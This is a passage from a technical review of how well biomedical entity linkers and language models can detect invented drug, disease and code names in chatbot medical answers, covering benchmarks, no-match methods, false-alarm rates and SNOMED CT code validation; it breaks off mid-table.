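Ye and Mitchell (2025), in *LLM as Entity Disambiguator for Biomedical Entity-Linking*, tested how well GPT-4o and four smaller models could choose the right concept from a list of candidates. The language model received the mention in its context, details of each candidate and similar examples from the training data. On a set of gene names, SapBERT ranked the right gene first only 19% of the time but included it in the top twenty 86% of the time. With GPT-4o choosing from SapBERT's candidates, accuracy rose to 75%. For disease names it rose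 only from 75% to 79%. When the candidates came from ArboEL, which had already used the context, GPT-4o lowered accuracy on diseases slightly, from 77% to 76%. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and might do better, but they still couldn't choose a concept that the search had failed to retrieve.

The prompt can also cause a wrong link. *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (2026) prompts Qwen3-8B to select an exact number of candidates from the list, which is reasonable when every mention has a matching concept. If a checker used the same prompt on the invented name "dimicillin", the model could follow the instructions only by choosing a real drug.

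### Results on hospital notes

The competition ran from December 2023 to March 2024 and used 272 discharge notes from a hospital in Boston. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds linked 74,808 mentions to 6,624 concepts in the May 2023 International Edition of SNOMED CT. They used only findings (which include diseases), procedures and body structures. They left out drugs, so the results don't directly measure how well a linker would handle "dimicillin".

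Contestants trained their systems on 204 notes, and the organisers tested them on the other 68. The three winners used quite different methods:

| System | Method | Macro IoU | Weighted IoU | Concepts in the training notes | Concepts only in the test notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary | 0.420 | 0.619 | 0.526 | 0.270 |
| SNOBERT | BERT models | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.521 | 0.235 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Fine-tuned generative models | 0.378 | 0.572 | 0.470 | 0.231 |

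(The last two columns also show IoU.)

KIRI and SNOBERT were effectively tied. A majority vote among the three systems scored only 0.442, because the systems tended to fail on the same concepts. Davidson and colleagues concluded that none of the entries was good enough for clinical decision support.

When two annotators worked on the same note, the overlap between their sets of links averaged 0.85, which Davidson and colleagues treat as the highest score a system could achieve. Some of the disagreements are about which of two near-identical concepts to use. For example, annotators usually linked the word "stable" to "patient's condition stable" rather than "symptom not changed". All three systems learned to do the same and failed completely on "symptom not changed". Other disagreements are about whether to link a phrase at all. Songsiritat found that annotators linked every occurrence of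 the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others. Born and colleagues re-annotated the notes partly because of such inconsistencies.

SNOMED International has continued the competition as an open benchmark with about 20 new hidden notes. On 18 October 2026, Songsiritat's system, SNO-PI, ranked first with a macro IoU of 0.539 and a weighted IoU of 0.663. The organisers' reference dictionary, which follows KIRI's approach, scored 0.458, and their reference system based on vector search and the language model Qwen3 scored 0.232. The dictionary's score is a better baseline for measuring progress than KIRI's 2024 score, because the new notes differ from the original test set. The benchmark specifies the November 2025 International Edition of SNOMED CT, but SNO-PI used the August 2025 Australian release, in which 100 of the concepts from the training notes are inactive.

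SNO-PI combines most of the methods described above. It finds possible mentions using a dictionary, a trained detector and the phrases that annotators linked in the training notes. SapBERT then retrieves ten candidate concepts for each mention, and seven rankers, one of them a fine-tuned language model, vote on whether to link the mention and to which concept.

Songsiritat also measured how much each stage lowers the score, using an earlier version of the system with six rankers and 68 notes kept out of training. That version scored 0.530. A perfect ranker would have raised the score to 0.824, and adding perfect retrieval would have raised it to 0.882. Detection errors accounted for the rest of the loss, so most of it came from ranking. Some ranking errors matter little to an existence check, such as picking a near neighbour of the right concept. But the ranker can also leave a mention unlinked,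 and if it wrongly does this to a real disease, the check raises a false alarm.

### Results on research abstracts

MedMentions, the largest test set for linking to the UMLS, contains 4,392 biomedical abstracts with about 350,000 mentions. Researchers often use a subset restricted to 21 broad types of concept. Kartchner and colleagues compared nine linkers on this subset in 2023, and an overlapping team, Bathala and colleagues, reran six of them in 2025. Both studies gave the linkers the correct mentions, so their results exclude errors in detecting mentions.

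| Linker | Main method | Recall@1, 2023 | Recall@1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArboEL | Ranking with context | 74.7% | 68.7% |
| ClusterEL | Ranking with context | 69.2% | not tested |
| SapBERT | Embeddings of names | 63.7% | 59.4% |
| SciSpacy | Matching of names | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| MetaMap | Dictionary and rules | 56.8% | not tested |
| KRISSBERT | Embeddings with context | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| MedLinker | Context and dictionary | 52.1% | not tested |
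| BioGenEL | Generating the concept's name | 52.0% | 56.1% |
| BioBART | Generating the concept's name | 49.6% | 56.9% |

The same linker's score could differ by six or seven points between the two comparisons. Bathala and colleagues attribute the differences to choices such as training settings and how the software prepares the vocabulary, so small gaps between scores from different papers are weak evidence that one linker is better.

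Results on this test do not appear to have improved much since then. In Garda and Leser's 2026 comparison of specialised linkers, the best result on MedMentions was 70.6%, from a 2024 system called BELHD, while BELXTR reached 69.5%. The comparison did not include large language models on this dataset. Narrower vocabularies are easier to link to. BELXTR reached about 89% to 90% on two sets of disease names and 95% on one set of chemical names, which includes drugs.

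### Unfamiliar concepts and abbreviations

Test mentions that resemble the training data raise all of these scores. Garda and Leser also tested BELXTR on versions of the test sets that left out duplicates, mentions that overlapped with the training data, and mentions that refer to more than one concept. Recall@1 fell from 89% to 74% on one set of diseases, from 90% to 76% on the other, and from 95% to 89% on the chemicals.

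The size of the drop depends on the method. Kartchner and colleagues found that linkers were less accurate on concepts absent from the training data than they were overall, by 5 percentage points for SapBERT, 8 for MetaMap, 16 for ArboEL and 56 for KRISSBERT. Methods that compare names lose less accuracy because they can use the vocabulary's entry for a concept even if no annotator has linked to it. ArboEL was still the most accurate on unseen concepts in MedMentions, followed by SapBERT, because its overall accuracy was higher.

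Labelled data will always leave out most concepts. Six people spent four weeks annotating the competition's 272 notes, which cover only about 3% of the roughly 219,000 concepts a linker can choose from. If a linker performed poorly on the other 97%, a vocabulary check would raise more false alarms about rare diseases.

Abbreviations cause similar problems. Kartchner and colleagues ran the linkers with and without a program that looks for definitions in the text, such as "atopic dermatitis (AD)", and replaces the short form with the long one. The program improved accuracy on abbreviated mentions by 46 percentage points for MetaMap, 45 for SapBERT and 23 for ArboEL. It didn't help with genes, probably because scientists use the short forms of gene names more than the long ones.

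Researchers usually define abbreviations in their papers, but doctors writing notes often don't, and neither do patients who copy from those notes. If a patient asks a chatbot about "SOBOE" (shortness of breath on exertion), the software has no definition to find. It needs a list of common medical abbreviations or a model that can infer the meaning from the context.

### From test sets to chatbot answers

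A chatbot's answer should in some ways be easier to process than a discharge note or a research abstract, because chatbots usually write full sentences and spell terms out. But they also use everyday expressions such as "water tablet" and "blood thinner", and mix medical terms with advice and reassurance. The patient's own messages add misspellings and brand names. Kartchner and colleagues excluded hospital records and patients' writing from their comparison because they consider linking in such texts a different task. They mention separate test sets for patients' language, including one that links Reddit posts to SNOMED CT.

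*HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* raises the same concern about linking tools in general. Developers train and test them on one or a few collections, and users then apply them to texts with other subjects and styles. In Garda and Leser's results, for example, BELXTR was more accurate than BELHD on both sets of disease names when each was trained and tested on the same collection. On diseases in a different collection of abstracts, BELHD did slightly better, with an F1 of 84.3% against 83.3%. If the order of two systems can change between collections of abstracts, it could also change between abstracts and chatbot answers.

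A developer checking a chatbot is also unlikely to have thousands of labelled answers to train on. *BioELX* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate linking is without them. Its retrieval stage, which used no labelled examples from MedMentions, ranked the right concept first for 53.3% of the mentions, compared with 50.3% for a multilingual version of SapBERT. Adding a ranker or a current language model should help, but linkers trained on the same kind of text score much higher than either figure.

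### Terms that the software never finds

A vocabulary check differs from ordinary linking mainly in how much it depends on detecting every mention. When the software links a mention to the wrong real disease, it has at least detected the mention. But if the software misses the invented drug "dimicillin", no later step can flag it, and the answer passes as though it contained no invented terms.

Invented terms are probably harder to detect than the scores suggest, because they normally have no examples in the training data, and the winning systems often missed concepts that had few. Davidson and colleagues examined the 1,260 concepts on which all three winning systems did worst. The systems completely missed about half of the text (measured in characters) that annotators had linked to these concepts, compared with about 12% for the other concepts. Over 90% of these misses involved 263 concepts,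 of which only four had more than five examples in the training data.

Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, found that the best detectors of the time were much weaker on new names and new concepts than their overall scores suggested. The detectors had trouble with names that do not follow a regular pattern. Dimicillin might therefore be one of the easier inventions to detect, because it ends like a penicillin and follows the word "taking". A name like "bixonimania" has fewer such cues.

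A high detection score can hide this weakness. In Songsiritat's tests, SNO-PI's list of possible mentions included 94% of those the annotators had marked. But two of its three sources are the names in SNOMED CT and the phrases from the training notes. An invented name is in neither, so only the third source, a trained detector, could find it, and the 94% does not show how well that detector works alone. A pure dictionary system such as KIRI has no trained detector and finds only names it already contains, so it can be one of the best linkers on hospital notes and still skip "dimicillin" without a warning.

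Invented phrases made from real words are another problem. *PhantomBench* includes the invented disease "urodynamic carotid stenosis". A dictionary would find "carotid stenosis", link it correctly and ignore the first word, so the check would report a valid match for a disease that does not exist. To avoid this, the detector has to mark the whole phrase and the software has to reject partial matches. But that rule would also reject harmless descriptions, such as "severe carotid stenosis", unless the software were set to ignore words like "severe".

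A developer could instead ask a language model to list every phrase the answer presents as a medical entity, whether or not it is real. This avoids depending on the vocabulary to find the terms, although in the tests by Born and colleagues even the best model missed nearly half of the mentions in hospital notes. The software also can't reject an invented term it hasn't detected. If it detects 80% of invented terms and correctly rejects 90% of those, it catches 72% overall. Even if it rejected every invented term it detected, it would catch only 80%.

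## Deciding that a term matches nothing

After the software retrieves ampicillin and other penicillins as candidates for "dimicillin", it has to reject them all. A linker can catch invented entities only if it can reject every candidate, and many linkers can't.

### Why linkers return the nearest concept

A vector search returns the names closest to the mention, and some name is always the closest, however far away it is.

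Ranking the candidates doesn't show whether any of them matches the term. Many rankers convert raw scores into shares that add up to 1, by dividing e^score for each candidate by the sum of e^score over all of them. Candidates with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do candidates with scores of −8, −9 and −10, because only the differences between scores matter. A high share means that a candidate scored higher than the others on the list, but they may all be poor matches.

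Test sets have given developers little reason to build linkers that can return "no match". Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learn to Not Link* that recent linkers are generally built on the assumption that every mention has a correct entry. The linker in *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026) still cannot return "no match", and its developers left unlinkable mentions out of their evaluation.

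A link from a term to a UMLS concept is weak evidence that the term exists. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) reports a manual check of all 219 UMLS links that two common linkers, SciSpacy and MetaMap, returned for 40 answer options in medical exam questions. Only 47% of SciSpacy's links and 36% of MetaMap's were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be informative, although MetaMap found at least one correct concept for every option.

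Forcing a model to choose a concept can also hide errors. When Born and colleagues made language models choose from five retrieved SNOMED CT concepts, the models almost stopped producing non-existent codes, but their precision was only 16% to 20%. Nearly all the wrong codes were real, so they would pass a check that a code exists.

The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) lists four common ways for a linker to decide that a term has no match. It can do so when its search finds no candidates, or when the best score falls below a threshold. Developers can also add "no match" to the list of candidates, or train a separate classifier to accept or reject the final link. More recent systems use a language model to judge the candidates.

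### Exact matches and similarity thresholds

The strictest check accepts a mention only if it exactly matches a name in the vocabulary, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It would flag "dimicillin", but also many real terms. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (Dilworth, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 15.1% of 54,986 searches that people typed into a SNOMED CT browser matched the wording of a concept. Some of those searches may have been unfinished words, so terms in a chatbot's full sentences would probably match more often.

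A similarity threshold allows for misspellings. One common measure uses edit distance, the smallest number of letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer name)

The table applies it to a misspelling of asthma, the invented drug from the earlier examples, and the non-existent brain structure that Med-Gemini reported.

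| Text | Real name | Edits | Longer length | Similarity | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asma | asthma | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | Accept |
| dimicillin | ampicillin | 3 | 10 | 0.70 | Reject |
| basilar ganglia | basal ganglia | 3 | 15 | 0.80 | Reject |

No threshold classifies all three terms correctly. Accepting "asma" requires a threshold of 0.67 or lower, which also accepts both invented terms, "dimicillin" and "basilar ganglia". Rejecting both inventions requires a threshold above 0.80, and the check then flags asthma, a real condition, as non-existent. A threshold of 0.75 would catch "dimicillin" but would flag "asma" and accept "basilar ganglia".

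The misspelling scores lowest because it is short, so two missing letters lower its similarity by a third, while the invented names contain long stretches of real ones. Another common measure divides the number of three-letter sequences that two names share by the number that occur in either. It also ranks the misspelling last, giving 0 for "asma", 0.41 for "basilar ganglia" and 0.45 for "dimicillin". These three examples show that the problem exists, but not how often it would occur. A developer could fix this case by adding "asma" to the list of accepted names.

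In practice, thresholds vary widely. The dictionary tool QuickUMLS has a default of 0.7, which Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, kept when they compared it with other linkers. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) describes software that maps diagnoses to SNOMED CT in four passes, each applied only to the terms that the previous ones left unmatched:

1. It looks for an exact match among the concept names.
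2. It converts the diagnosis's ICD-10 code to a SNOMED CT concept using a published map.
3. It accepts names with a spelling similarity of at least 0.95.
4. It accepts the nearest SapBERT vector if the similarity is at least 0.70.

The last two thresholds are on different scales, so 0.70 is not necessarily looser than 0.95. But a term goes unmatched only if it fails every pass, so a strict spelling rule can't stop a later pass from accepting an invented term. This design suits the software's purpose of finding a code for as many real diagnoses as possible, but an existence check built the same way would probably miss more invented terms.

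### What vectors and context change

Comparing vectors instead of spelling should reduce false alarms when patients use everyday words for real conditions, but it may make invented terms harder to reject. If a model has learned that "-cillin" indicates a penicillin, it may place "dimicillin" close to real penicillins. Mo and colleagues tested each drug ending with ten nonsense stems in two language models. Few endings made the models infer the expected drug class every time, but many of the strongest belonged to classes of cancer drugs, such as PARP and EGFR inhibitors. They didn't test SapBERT, but if it behaves similarly, a threshold that catches one invented drug could miss another whose ending more strongly suggests a drug class.

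Context helps when a term matches the name of an entry but refers to something else. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Peter Blackburn, a journalist in a news report from Brussels. Wikipedia had entries for a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name, and only the surrounding words show that he is none of them.

Context may mislead when a medical term is invented, because a fluent answer will often supply details that make the nearest real concept look right. In "she is taking dimicillin for a throat infection", everything around the name fits a penicillin. In "an old infarct in the left basilar ganglia", the surrounding words fit the basal ganglia.

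Comparing entity types can sometimes help. Zhu and colleagues trained a linker to predict a mention's type, such as person or film, and compare it with the type of each candidate. On one widely used test set, the share of unlinkable mentions it recognised rose from 45% to 59%. A medical version could reject a link between a supposed drug and a body part, but it would not distinguish dimicillin from ampicillin, since both appear to be drugs.

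### Training a linker to choose "no match"

*Reveal the Unknown* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BLINKout, a linker that treats "no match" as one of the candidates. After the usual vector search, it replaces the last retrieved concept with a special no-match entry. If the ranker gives that entry the highest score, the linker leaves the term unmatched.

A vocabulary has no description of "no match", so the model has to learn to recognize one from mentions that have no concept. Few test sets contain such mentions, so Dong and colleagues created some in two ways. They deleted a random 10% or 20% of the concepts from a vocabulary, which made mentions of those concepts unlinkable. They also gave the linker an older release of the UMLS (2014AB) than the one annotators had used to link the MedMentions abstracts (2017AA). Diseases added between the two releases, such as Curry-Jones syndrome,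 then had no match. This second test covered only diseases, and 103 of its 1,988 mentions (5.2%) were unlinkable.

They also used a set of hospital notes in which annotators had marked 32% of the test mentions as having no suitable concept. Some of these mentions, such as soft tissue swelling, were real findings that fell outside the disorder types the annotators could choose from. A no-match label in these notes therefore doesn't always mean that SNOMED CT lacks the concept.

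In the table below, precision is the share of no-match decisions that were correct, and recall is the share of unlinkable mentions that the method identified. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of linkable mentions that each method wrongly rejected.

| Method | Hospital notes: precision | Hospital notes: recall | Older release: precision | Older release: recall | Older release: wrongly rejected |
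|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 84.7% | 92.6% | 26.6% | 98.1% | 15% |
| Separate classifier | 49.1% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 37.9% | 27% |
| Threshold on SapBERT's ranking score | 71.3% | 64.7% | 16.9% | 81.6% | 22% |
| No-match candidate without training | 79.8% | 73.5% | 18.6% | 74.8% | 18% |
| BLINKout, ten candidates | 90.0% | 89.8% | 57.3% | 79.6% | 3.2% |
| BLINKout, tuned | 91.4% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 72.8% | 0.6% |

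The hand-written rules return no match whenever they can't link a mention to a concept. They caught nearly every disease missing from the older release, but about three-quarters of their no-match decisions were wrong. Tuned BLINKout missed more of these diseases but made far fewer false no-match decisions. Both methods had an overall accuracy of 82.9% on this test, so that figure alone does not show the difference.

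Thresholds did poorly partly because a linker can give a wrong answer a very high score. In one case where the correct answer was "no match", the threshold method gave hyperglycaemia a score of 1.00. The best threshold for one version of the linker also ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 across the five test sets, so a developer can't assume that a setting that worked elsewhere will work on new data.

Training made the no-match candidate much more useful. After Dong and colleagues deleted the concept for bone loss from a vocabulary, the untrained version selected "tooth eruption disorder", which scored 0.43 against 0.32 for "no match". BLINKout, the trained version, selected "no match" with a score of 1.00.

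Better information about real concepts also helped, because a model given more of a concept's names is less likely to treat an unfamiliar wording as a missing concept. On the older release, adding synonyms raised BLINKout's F1 for no-match decisions from 38% to 48%, and starting from SapBERT instead of a general language model raised it to 67%. Tuning, which included retrieving 50 candidates instead of ten, raised it to 79%.

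These results may be a poor guide to how well BLINKout would detect invented terms. It was trained on 307 unlinkable mentions from the same collection of abstracts, and most of the test mentions referred to concepts that also occurred in the training data. It may therefore have learned some of the missing names individually, which it could not do with a newly invented name.

The other reservation is that every "unlinkable" disease in the older-release test was real. Rejecting Curry-Jones syndrome was correct in the experiment, but flagging it as invented in a chatbot's answer would be a false alarm. The experiment measures how well a linker detects terms missing from its vocabulary, and invented diseases are only one kind of missing term. Zhu and colleagues distinguish missing entities from ordinary phrases that don't name an entity, and found that training on examples of both improved no-match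 decisions. A medical checker would encounter both kinds as well as invented terms, and "no match" would be the correct result for all three.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge candidates without special training if its instructions allow it to reject them all. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, compared two ways of doing this on names in historical newspapers, music periodicals and classical commentaries, using open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one, a single prompt asked the model to select a candidate or return an empty answer. In the other, the model first answered whether any candidate matched, and chose one only if the answer was yes.

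Asking the yes-or-no question separately generally helped the model find more of the names that had no entry. With a single prompt, it tended to pick one of the candidates. But when nearly every name had an entry, the separate question caused too many wrong rejections, and the single prompt worked better. Results also depended on the model and language. Gemma 3 27B identified only 18% of the unlinkable names in Swedish newspapers.

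One version of the system saved computing time by skipping the language model whenever the vector search returned a high score. This would be risky in an existence check, because an invented name that closely resembles a real one, such as "basilar ganglia", could score highly and never reach the model that might have rejected it.

Lamarche and Zouag's system, UMCR, lets a language model search the vocabulary repeatedly, read definitions and look at a concept's parents, children and siblings. The model must accept a concept or reject them all within eight actions. A model checking "dimicillin" could look through the listed penicillins and see that the name isn't among them, instead of relying on the few names that a first search returned. A further step reviews each link and can discard it.

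UMCR, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had an average F1 of 0.51 for finding and linking terms across 11 test sets. Five other systems that needed no labelled training data averaged between 0.27 and 0.40. Letting the model explore the vocabulary, instead of giving it a fixed list of candidates, raised F1 by an average of 7 percentage points on four of the sets. These scores combine detection, linking and refusal, so they don't measure how often the model would reject an invented term. Exploration is also slow, taking an estimated 2 to 18 seconds per sentence.

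Another approach uses the language model's internal signals. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers on these signals in 16 open models to sort statements into true, false and neither. Their medical data include 1,000 statements about made-up drugs and diseases, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". They found that the models have a signal for "neither" distinct from those for true and false.

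A developer could use this signal to flag sentences about entities the model has no information about, without finding or linking any terms. But this requires access to the model's internals and, like asking the model directly, might not distinguish a rare disease from an invented one.

### Real descriptions without a concept of their own

Some phrases match no concept because they are more specific than anything in the vocabulary. In an example from Dilworth and colleagues, a patient has "cold-induced tingling in fingers". SNOMED CT has no such concept, but it has "paresthesia of finger", which covers tingling from any cause, so it would be wrong to flag the patient's phrase as invented.

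Dilworth and colleagues, including a researcher at SNOMED International, trained models to return a broader concept when a phrase has no exact match. The models place general concepts near the centre of a curved space and specific ones near its edge. The software ranks possible parent concepts by combining their distance from the phrase with how much more general they are.

They tested this on 100 hand-checked phrases and on concepts that appeared in the 2017 release of SNOMED CT but not in the 2014 one. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 ÷ the position of the first correct answer, so a method that always ranked it second would score 0.50. When any ancestor up to four levels above the direct parent counted as correct, the best model scored 0.50 on diseases and SapBERT scored 0.39. On a broader set that also included procedures and drugs, the best model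 scored 0.54 and SapBERT 0.26. When only the direct parent counted, SapBERT did better on diseases, with 0.38 against 0.30.

This method could help a checker explain an unmatched phrase, but it can't show whether the phrase describes something real, because it always returns a parent. For "dimicillin" it might well return "penicillin", which would also be the correct parent for a real new penicillin.

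### How many flags would be right

The rarer inventions are, the lower the false-alarm rate has to be for flags to be useful. Consider a hypothetical system that checks 10,000 mentions, of which 50 are invented, and catches 90% of the inventions:

| Share of real mentions wrongly flagged | Inventions caught | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | about 498 | about 543 | 8% |
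| 0.5% | 45 | about 50 | about 95 | 47% |

In general, let p be the share of mentions that are invented, c the share of inventions that the check catches, and f the share of real mentions that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

When inventions are rare, the false alarm rate f affects the share of correct flags far more than the catch rate c does. If the system with 5% false alarms caught every invention instead of 90% of them, the share of correct flags would rise only from 8% to 9%. More than half of the flags are right only if f is below p × c ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of mentions that are invented. In this example, that limit is about 0.45%. For nine in ten flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one real mention in 2,000.

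The results from Santini and colleagues show the same effect in real data. About 26% of the names in the newspaper collection had no entry, compared with about 2.4% in the commentary collection. In the English texts, 70% of the model's no-match decisions were right for newspapers, but only 10% were right for commentaries. If the English texts had the same share of names without entries as the whole collections, the model wrongly rejected about 12% of the names with entries in the newspapers and about 5% in the commentaries, so its no-match decisions were less reliable in the commentaries despite the lower error rate on these names. Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model also caught a smaller share of the names without entries in the commentaries (22%, compared with 80% in the newspapers), and the two results come from different prompts.

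The formula can also be applied to Dong and colleagues' results, assuming that 0.5% of mentions are invented. If tuned BLINKout caught invented terms as often as it caught diseases missing from the older release, with the same false alarm rate, about 37% of its flags would be right. Under the same assumptions, the figure for the hand-written rules would be 3%. The real figures could be quite different, because chatbot answers differ from research abstracts and invented terms may be easier or harder to catch than real diseases missing from a vocabulary.

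For clinicians, the number of flags matters as well as the share that are right. If each answer contained 20 medical terms, a clinician would see about one wrong warning per answer with 5% false alarms, and about one in every ten answers with 0.5%. People who see eleven wrong warnings for every right one will probably learn to dismiss them all, including the one about dimicillin. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate is therefore better suited to selecting terms for a second check than to warning clinicians directly. If the second check cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept all the correct flags, the result would be the same as the 0.5% row in the table. The second check would have to avoid repeating the first one's mistakes, for example by searching a different vocabulary.

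Better linking cannot eliminate false alarms, because some real terms are missing from the vocabulary. If 1% of the real mentions in the example had no entry, a perfect linker would still flag those roughly 100 mentions. It would also flag all 50 invented ones, so only a third of its flags would be correct.

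## Checking the codes a model writes

Codes are easier to check than names, because only an exact match counts, but they are harder for a model to learn. Nothing in the number 22298006 suggests a heart attack, so the model has to memorise it. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on pairs of terms and identifiers. A model trained on gene symbols, which resemble ordinary words and abbreviations, could partly generalise to pairs it had never seen, but models trained on the arbitrary identifiers of the Human Phenotype Ontology and the Gene Ontology could not. For this reason, some developers don't rely on the model's codes. The software behind *Synthetic Hospital* treats the codes its language model proposes only as candidates and settles the final ones by lookup.

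### What the digits show

Software can check the internal structure of a SNOMED CT code, which SNOMED International describes in *SCTID representation*. The table shows the parts of the code for a heart attack and of a longer sample code from SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers*.

| Part | 22298006 | 10989121108 |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | 22298 | 1 |
| Namespace | none | 0989121 |
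| Partition | 00 | 10 |
| Check digit | 6 | 8 |

The simplest test is whether a code has the right format. A SNOMED CT code consists of 6 to 18 digits, so this test rejects 787-2, a LOINC code that GPT-5.2 wrote when the prompt asked for SNOMED CT.

The check digit comes next, and software can calculate it from the digits before it. SNOMED International included it to catch typing and copying mistakes.

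The partition shows what kind of thing the number identifies. According to SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier*, 00 marks a concept from the International Edition and 10 a concept from an extension, while 01 and 11 mark descriptions, the individual names of concepts. The number 100014 is a well-formed identifier, but it would be an error in a diagnosis field because it identifies a description.

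A code from an extension also contains a seven-digit namespace that identifies the organisation that issued the code. Software can look up the namespace in a public registry. Born and colleagues found about a dozen namespaces in the models' output that are not in the registry, such as 3000119.

### Working out a check digit

SNOMED CT uses a method that the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. As SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* explains, the software reads the code from right to left and keeps a running value, which starts at 0. For each digit it does two things:

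1. It replaces the digit with another one, using a table in which the replacement depends on the digit's position.
2. It combines the replacement with the running value, using a second table, to get the new running value.

The code passes if the running value ends at 0.

The method combines two values using the second table rather than ordinary addition. The table treats 0 to 4 as rotations of a regular pentagon and 5 to 9 as reflections, and gives the single movement equivalent to making one movement and then the other. The order of the movements can change the result, which helps the method catch swapped digits.

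The table below works through the real code for a heart attack and the same code with its third digit changed from 2 to 3.

| Step | Digit in 22298006 | Replacement | Running value | Digit in 22398006 | Replacement | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
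| 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The calculation ends at 0 for the real code, which passes, and at 3 for the altered code, which fails. Verhoeff's method catches every change to a single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits. It misses 2% to 3% of the errors that people typically make with numbers.

The check digit is less effective at catching a number that a model has made up. For any earlier digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the running value to 0. After 2239800 that digit is 8, so 22398008 passes whether or not SNOMED International has ever assigned it. If a model picks the final digit at random, the number will pass a tenth of the time.

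ICD codes have no check digit, so for them a program has to go straight from the format to the official list.

### Presence, status, edition and name

Only a lookup in the release can establish that a well-formed code exists. If the software discards every code it can't find, no non-existent code gets through. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) gives a short proof of this for a system that assigns ICD-10 codes. The system assigns a code only after finding it in the official codebook, so every code it assigns must be in the codebook. The paper offers no guarantee against real codes for conditions the patient doesn't have.

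A SNOMED CT release also lists retired concepts, marked as inactive. Software that looks up a code without checking its status will accept them. A retired code is real and may be correct in an old record, but in a new answer it suggests that the model learned the code from outdated text.

The software also needs the right edition, because countries add their own codes. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health data, refers to a standard way of labelling a code with its edition and release date. Without that label, a program could check a British code against the US Edition and wrongly report it as invented.

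The last test checks whether the code matches the name beside it. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to map 48 drug terms to OMOP, a common format for research databases that gives each concept its own number. Their system can run on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Without access to the vocabulary, the model got none right. Five of its numbers did not exist, and the other 43 belonged to a different concept from the one named. A presence check would have caught only the five that did not exist. OMOP numbers have no check digit or other internal structure, which may be why so many of the guesses matched real concepts.

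When the model could search the vocabulary, all 48 of its numbers were valid. In a larger test of 150 terms for drugs, measurements and procedures, the model found a real concept for every term. Reviewers compared 142 of these choices with earlier mappings by human experts. They judged 12 of the model's choices and 35 of the experts' mappings completely wrong.

Comparing a code with the name beside it has some of the same difficulty as matching names, because the software has to recognise every accepted synonym. The comparison also misses errors when the code and name are both wrong but match each other. In an example from *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), a note mentioned type 2 diabetes with neuropathy, and a model gave 73211009, the code for diabetes mellitus in general, instead of 44054006, the code for type 2. If the model had written "diabetes mellitus"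 beside its code, the comparison would have missed the error.

Such near misses are common in billing codes too. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that most of them occur at the most specific levels of ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10. The paper adds a second step that compares the chosen code with its neighbours, and in one case this step found the right code for pain in the left knee. The paper also describes a model that misread a haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and assigned a diabetes code. That code could pass every test above, because the mistake was in reading the note.

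### Invented codes in discharge summaries

Born and colleagues measured how often recent models fail these tests. Their data are the 272 discharge summaries from the SNOMED CT linking competition, with revised annotations, and the models worked on the 68 set aside for testing. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each did so in four settings:

- **Supplied mentions:** the prompt listed every annotated mention, and the model had to give a code for each.
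- **Character positions:** the model found the mentions itself and gave a code and the exact start and end of each one, counted in characters.
- **Quoted mentions:** the model found the mentions, quoted them and gave a code for each, without counting characters.
- **Retrieval:** the model quoted the mentions, a search program found five SNOMED CT concepts for each, and the model chose among them.

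| Setting | Model | Non-existent, share of all codes written | Non-existent, share of distinct codes | Retired, share of distinct codes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied mentions | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 4.3% | 29.8% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 45.3% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 4.0% | 38.8% |
| Character positions | GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 4.6% | 58.8% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
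| | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Quoted mentions | GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 4.6% | 72.3% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 4.7% | 68.5% |
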